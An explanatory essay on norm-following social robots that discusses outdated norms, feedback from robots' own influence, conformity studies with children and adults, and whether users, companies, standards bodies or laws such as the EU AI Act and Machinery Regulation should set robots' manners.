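Many Europeans stopped shaking hands within a few weeks at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. A robot that continued to offer its hand would have followed an outdated and perhaps dangerous norm. Robots that learn from old material have the same problem, since children's stories from 20 years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that most parents have dropped.

A change in norms is hard to recognise while it is happening. Someone who wore jeans to a bank 20 years ago might have seemed rude then and ahead of fashion later. If people stopped shaking hands, a robot that gave equal weight to everything it had seen in the past year would need about six months before most of its evidence reflected the change. If it counted only the past week, it would adapt in four days, but it might also drop a good norm after a few days with ill-mannered guests.

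Robots can also change norms by their presence. The philosophers imagine a robot that copies a nurse's bedside manner but can't give medicine or deal with emergencies. Patients would have to remember not to ask it for more painkillers, and nurses would have to learn not to leave it alone with a patient for too long. In time, people may also come to accept that a machine without feelings can provide care, a view the philosophers think there are good reasons to reject.

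This objection is weaker against norm-following in particular, because a rude nursing robot would also change the ward's routines. The new norms may also be better. A patient who hates having a stranger help her in the bathroom might be glad if it became normal for a machine to do it. But good manners create a special risk, because a patient may assume that a robot with a nurse's manner also has a nurse's abilities.

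### Would better learning help?

It is tempting to think that a robot could avoid these troubles by learning continuously from the people around it. That would help with some and make others worse:

| Trouble | Likely effect of learning from the people around the robot |
|---|---|
| Norm biases | Better, if the robot also learns from minorities |
| Paternalism | Better if it learns from its users, but not if it learns from staff and applies the norms to patients |
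| Tyranny of the majority | Worse, because common behaviour outweighs rare behaviour |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Worse, because people hide their real views |
| Paths of least resistance | Worse, because the robot copies habits that people want to lose |
| Outdated norms | Better, although it may mistake rudeness for change |
| Norm change caused by robots | Little direct help, and the robot may learn from its own influence |

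Robots that learn norms from behavior they have influenced could be a serious problem in a building with many robots. Suppose half of 60 employees still shake hands and 20 robots always do. If each robot counts everyone it sees, including other robots, the share of handshakers appears to be about 62% instead of 50%, even though no person has changed their behavior. Designers can exclude robots from the count fairly easily, but it is harder to exclude people who shake hands only because a robot held out its hand first.

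The philosophers don't want researchers to give up on norm-compliant robots. They recommend that roboticists learn from social science and political philosophy, update robots' norms regularly, and design robots together with users, including people from marginalised groups. They also suggest using focus groups to ask whether people endorse a norm or follow it only because they think others expect it.

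Including marginalised groups is the best remedy for norm bias, because a Muslim woman on the design team would probably have questioned the rule about uncovered faces at once. Focus groups seem less suitable for discovering pluralistic ignorance, since people who hide their views from colleagues may well hide them in the group too. An anonymous questionnaire would be better, with one question about whether the respondent supports the norm and another about how many colleagues do. If 30% of the care home's staff support the eight o'clock rule but on average they guess that 80% do, the manager has found pluralistic ignorance. She could then tell the staff the results, and they might drop the rule before anyone programs it into a robot.

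Most people who answer a questionnaire may sincerely support an unjust norm, so somebody has to set limits that no vote or learning process may override, such as a rule against treating people worse because of their race.

### Do people pick up norms from robots?

Jackson and Williams's experiments on clarifying questions, including the one with the cash boxes, suggest that robots can influence people's norms, at least briefly. They don't show a lasting change, such as greater tolerance of theft a week later.

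Children may be easier to influence than adults. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer and colleagues (2018) repeated a classic test of conformity with a group of small humanoid robots. Participants had the easy task of saying which of several lines matched another in length, but the robots sometimes all gave the same wrong answer first. Adults conformed to a group of people but not to the robots. Children aged seven to nine got 87% right alone and 75% right with the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answer.

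A child can check the length of a line by looking, but she can't check that way whether it is rude to interrupt. Robots might therefore influence her more on norms like this one than on the length of a line. They might also influence her less, because her parents and teachers correct her manners every day.

Robots can influence adults too. Lawrence's review includes a study in which groups of robots got people to conform, and how much they conformed depended on how much they knew and how much pressure they felt. In another study, a robot made unusual requests, such as asking people to throw letters in the trash or water a plant with orange juice. Whether the robot had seemed reliable did not affect whether people complied.

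In another study from the review, people who saw someone cheat in a robot's presence were more likely to cheat too, so a robot's presence alone doesn't necessarily make people behave better.

Everyday evidence comes mostly from voice assistants. In a 2019 YouGov survey, more than half of voice assistant users said they were rude to their assistants. Several scholars have reported that regular users can start to give other people abrupt orders too, but the survey doesn't support this claim, since someone may be rude to a voice assistant and still be polite to people.

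If children absorb norms from robots, a company that sells a talking robot to thousands of schools could influence the manners of many children. Parents and teachers therefore have a strong claim to know which norms the robot follows.

### Who decides?

People from different cultures want different manners from robots. In one study Lawrence reviewed, Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to trust a robot that gave its recommendations implicitly, as is normal in their culture. Another found that people's preferences about a robot's appearance, behaviour and uses varied between cultures, but their preferences about its autonomy and their control over it did not. If that holds more widely, manufacturers could make a robot's manners locally adjustable and give users everywhere the same controls.

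Users should decide about norms that affect only themselves, such as whether the robot greets them by their first name, but they shouldn't decide alone about norms that affect others. A delivery company's customers might vote for faster robots, but pedestrians and people on mobility scooters have to share the pavement with them. Nobody asked Chaney before the robot appeared on his pavement. Cities could consult disabled residents before allowing delivery robots.

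In practice, companies choose most of the norms a robot follows, because they set its defaults and many owners will never change them. Companies know their products best and have good commercial reasons to avoid offending anybody. But they also have a reason to choose whatever norms make customers like the robot, and those can include stereotypes.

Standards bodies could make the decisions more consistent. In 2025, a study group of the engineering association IEEE identified human-robot interaction as one of three areas in which humanoid robots need new standards, along with classification and stability. A standard could specify how a robot signals that it is about to move, or that any robot must stop when someone tells it to. It would be less suited to deciding how a robot should greet a widow, which depends too much on the place and the person. Who writes the standard also matters, because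 manufacturers can send engineers to committee meetings far more easily than care homes can send residents.

Few laws deal with manners. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A robot that played on a lonely man's affection to make him spend his savings might well fall under this ban. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, deals with manners more directly. It requires makers of machines with self-evolving behaviour to design them, where relevant, to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", including through words, gestures and facial expressions. It doesn't specify what is appropriate, so manufacturers and standards bodies will have to work that out.

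States can also take one side in a dispute about norms. France has banned face coverings in public places since 2011, while in other countries a receptionist robot that asked a woman to remove her niqab might expose its owner to a claim of religious discrimination. A manufacturer that sells the robot in both places has to make it behave differently in each. Even in France, the robot doesn't have to ask her itself. The building's manager can decide whether to raise the matter and answer for that decision if she complains.
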